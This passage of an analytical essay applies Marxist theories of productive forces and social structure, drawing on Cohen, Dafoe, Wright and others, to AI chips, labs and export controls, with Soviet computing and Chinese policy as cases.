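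The dispute does not follow Cohen's division, because skill is a productive force in his sense but the schools that teach it are part of social structure. If Glaeser and colleagues are right, good contract law matters less than some defenders of the social-structure view suppose, but organised teaching matters as much as ever. The evidence concerns national income over centuries, so it may help in judging which countries could build an AI industry in twenty years, but it can't show who will lack chips next year.

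### Competition as a selector

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that Cohen's theory lacked. Societies compete economically and militarily, and those that adopt more effective technologies, along with the institutions needed to use them, tend to defeat or outgrow those that don't. Dafoe thinks this reconciles two kinds of evidence. A historian who studies one factory sees people choosing between designs for many reasons, while one who studies continents over centuries sees competition limiting which choices last.

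Japan's leaders, for example, changed its social structure partly because they feared what better-armed countries would do to it. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Within twenty years a new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and was hiring foreign engineers.

The sociologist Alan Carling had earlier tried to rescue Cohen's theory with a similar argument about competition between societies. Chibber objects that Carling leaves it unclear how a victory would spread the winner's relations of production. The winners might instead exterminate the people they defeat, ending the defeated society's way of producing.

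Frontier AI poses another difficulty because only two countries are close to the front. With two competitors, luck or size can determine the winner, so the result is weak evidence of which institutions are better. Fear of losing can still bring change much faster than defeat. The United States and China are both changing laws and budgets because their leaders believe AI will bring power. They would do so even if that belief were wrong, so the speed of their response isn't evidence that chips confer the power they expect.

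### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union is a test of these theories, because it had excellent mathematicians and a government that badly wanted computers, but no private owners who could get rich by making them. Its engineers produced some good original designs, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6 from the late 1960s, which did about a million operations a second. Some users kept theirs for decades.

But Soviet factories built many incompatible models with little software. At the end of the 1960s the government decided, with its allies, to build a common family of computers that copied IBM's System/360, so they could run programs written for IBM machines. Lebedev opposed the plan. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and by the time the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM had announced the next generation.

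Part of the trouble was that the Soviet state paid managers bonuses for meeting output targets, so a manager who stopped a production line to introduce a better model could lose income. Ministries also protected their own authority. When the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network to help plan the economy, ministries fought over it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full plan.

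This history supports Brenner and Wood, because the state had the skills and the motive but its relations of production gave managers little reason to innovate. It also partly supports Dafoe, since competition with the United States pushed the Soviet government to build computers and then to copy them. Cohen could point out that the Soviet system collapsed in 1991, which fits his claim that relations of production give way when they hold back productive forces. But the system lasted for decades after its weakness in computing was obvious, and it fell for many reasons. A theory that allows that much delay can't help much in forecasting AI over five or ten years.

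The test is imperfect because Western countries also restricted sales of computers and manufacturing equipment to the Soviet bloc, so some of the lag was what the chip view predicts. Soviet institutions were also good at concentrating people and money on one goal, which is how they produced an atomic bomb and the first satellite. They were worse at steadily improving thousands of ordinary components. Building AI chips requires both abilities.

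### China's doctrine of productive forces

China's government now applies Marx's vocabulary to technology policy. In 2023 Xi Jinping began to speak of "new quality productive forces", by which he means advanced, innovative production that relies less on adding labour and capital. In January 2024 he told the Communist Party's Politburo that developing them requires new relations of production to match. He called for reforms to markets, education and the management of science. That March the government listed developing these forces as its top task for the year and announced a programme to spread AI through the economy.

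One change to relations of production concerns data. China had already declared data a factor of production, like land and labour, and since January 2024 it has let companies record certain data as assets in their accounts. In Pistor's terms, the state is helping to code a new asset. Officials are doing this because they think the technology needs it, as Cohen's theory would suggest.

Xi's claim resembles Cohen's, but it is an instruction as well as an explanation. Cohen had trouble saying who selects the relations that suit technology. In Xi's doctrine the party selects them, so the result depends on politics. Officials may misjudge which relations suit the technology, and they are unlikely to conclude that it requires less party control. Levine and Wright would add that officials can want suitable relations without having the capacity to create them.

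Other Marxists deny that technology is an independent driver at all. In *Review of G. A. Cohen, Karl Marx’s Theory of History*, Tomlinson argues that Cohen was wrong to separate the material side of production from the social side. Tomlinson reads Marx's "material" as meaning human activity, which is social from the start. Matteo Pasquinelli applies a similar idea to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), arguing that the design of AI systems imitates how people organise work and social life more than it imitates the brain.

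Their argument is convincing about how technologies come to exist, since people designed both the chips and the models for particular purposes. It is less convincing about finished objects, because a processor's speed and memory limit a cooperative and a corporation equally, whatever social relations produced it. Even if Tomlinson's objection makes it pointless to ask whether technology or society comes first in general, one could still ask who can deny processors to others.

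### What makes one cause more important

Erik Olin Wright and Andrew Levine later wrote *Reconstructing Marxism* (1992) with the philosopher Elliott Sober. They conclude that saying one cause has priority over another makes sense only as a claim about quantity. It can mean that the cause accounts for more of the differences among actual cases, or that it has a stronger effect.

The answer can therefore depend on which cases one compares. Suppose that a lab can build a frontier model if it has both enough chips and a skilled team, but not otherwise. Of 100 labs, 90 have a skilled team and 20 have enough chips, and the two are unrelated, so 18 labs succeed. That is 90% of the labs with enough chips but only 20% of the labs with skilled teams, so chips seem to matter far more. If the numbers were reversed, teams would seem to matter far more, even though a lab would still need both.

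Researchers disagree about AI partly because they compare different labs. Those who compare American labs, most of which can rent good chips, tend to attribute success to talent and management, while those who compare American with Chinese labs see a large difference in chips. Both groups could be right about the labs they studied.

Wright argues in written replies to his students, *Reading Interrogations #7. Causal Primacy* (2004), that a cause that sets limits is not in general more important than one that selects within them. For example, the contents of a fruit basket limit what people can take, and their tastes explain which fruit they take. By the same reasoning, hardware is not more fundamental than society just because it sets the limits within which society chooses. A cause can also work through another cause. If children from richer families do better at school because they have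 higher aspirations, it makes no sense to ask whether family background or aspirations matter more, because aspirations are how background has its effect.

An export control and the chip shortage it causes are two stages of one process, so they can't be ranked by importance. It would make sense instead to compare the shortage with a separate cause of delay, such as weak training methods.

### Four kinds of dependence

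*Marx's Theory of Revolutionary Change* quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who separates two uses of Marx's claim. It can explain why a society has a certain economic structure at one time, and it can explain how such structures change through history. For AI it helps to divide "depends on" further, into four relations:

- **Origin:** what a thing needed in order to arise.
- **Identity:** what makes it the thing it is, so that without this it would be something else.
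- **Upkeep:** what keeps it working.
- **Veto:** whose refusal would stop it.

One of these can hold without another. A chip needs ASML's machines to be made but not to keep running. A power company can shut down a data centre without having helped design anything inside it. The table applies all four to a chip already in use, a frontier lab that rents its hardware, and a loan secured by chips, such as CoreWeave's.

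| Dependence | Chip | Laboratory | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Decades of research, specialised factories and buyers for earlier chips | Trained researchers, published methods, investors and chips | A customer's promise to pay, and lenders who trust it |
| Identity | Its circuits | People who work together on frontier models | A debt that courts will enforce |
| Upkeep | Electricity, cooling, software and technicians | Salaries, rented chips and new recruits | Customer payments and working chips |
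| Veto within a year | Whoever operates it or supplies its power | Its staff acting together, its cloud providers or its government | The customer, by not paying |

Only the loan depends on law for its identity. Without an enforceable duty to repay, it would be a gift or a gamble. A chip would still be the same chip if every contract disappeared, although officials could change whether it counts as restricted by editing a rule. The lab is a less certain case, but if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft in 2023, most people would probably have said the lab had moved with them.

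### One year and twenty years

Over one year, a lab mostly has to rely on the people, chips and institutions that already exist. If Nvidia and TSMC refused to supply it, the chips it already used would keep running, but it would fall behind competitors that were adding more. If its cloud provider disconnected it, the lab's work would stop within hours. Improving universities or contract law would take too long to help. A court order to restore service might help, but only if it came quickly and the provider obeyed.

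Over twenty years, the conditions that produced a lab's chips and staff matter again, because both must be replaced. If chips last five years, a lab that operates for twenty needs three complete replacements after its first set. It therefore depends on everything needed to make new chips, including trained engineers, EUV machines and companies willing to invest. Most of its staff will also have left or retired by then, so the lab will need universities to train their successors and immigration rules that let it hire them.

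The March 2026 loan ends in 2032, so a cloud company that pays for its chips this way might need three or four successive loans over twenty years. If lenders lost confidence in the courts, existing chips would keep running, but the next loan would cost more or might not be available. A decline in the legal system might take years to affect the supply of chips, whereas a customer's refusal to pay can damage a loan within months.

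AI systems could also take over the research within those twenty years, and the staff would then lose most of their veto to whoever controlled the chips. In Cohen's terms, one productive force would have replaced another, and power would have shifted without any change in the law.

### Where the two views conflict

In these terms, the chip view is mainly about who holds a veto this year, and the social-structure view is mainly about origins and long-term maintenance. The evidence supports both claims, which are compatible.

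The two views conflict over how long a veto lasts. Some defenders of the social-structure view expect a capable country to build an adequate substitute for missing chips within several years. The strong form of the chip view requires the leaders to keep improving fast enough that the excluded country can't catch up. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but its institutions discouraged innovation. China's institutions are much better at innovation, and its labs have stayed within months of the American leaders, partly by using American chips. Neither country's experience yet shows how long a capable country would take to replace the whole supply chain.

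They also differ on whether institutions only shape who controls chips, or whether control of chips can also change institutions. The strict social-structure view is that prior social arrangements decide who controls AI. But people who control chips can demand changes to those arrangements. If G42 sells a majority stake to keep its easy access to American processors, for example, a shortage of chips will have changed who owns the company. American law made the shortage possible, but it would have had little influence on Abu Dhabi if G42 could have bought equally good chips elsewhere.
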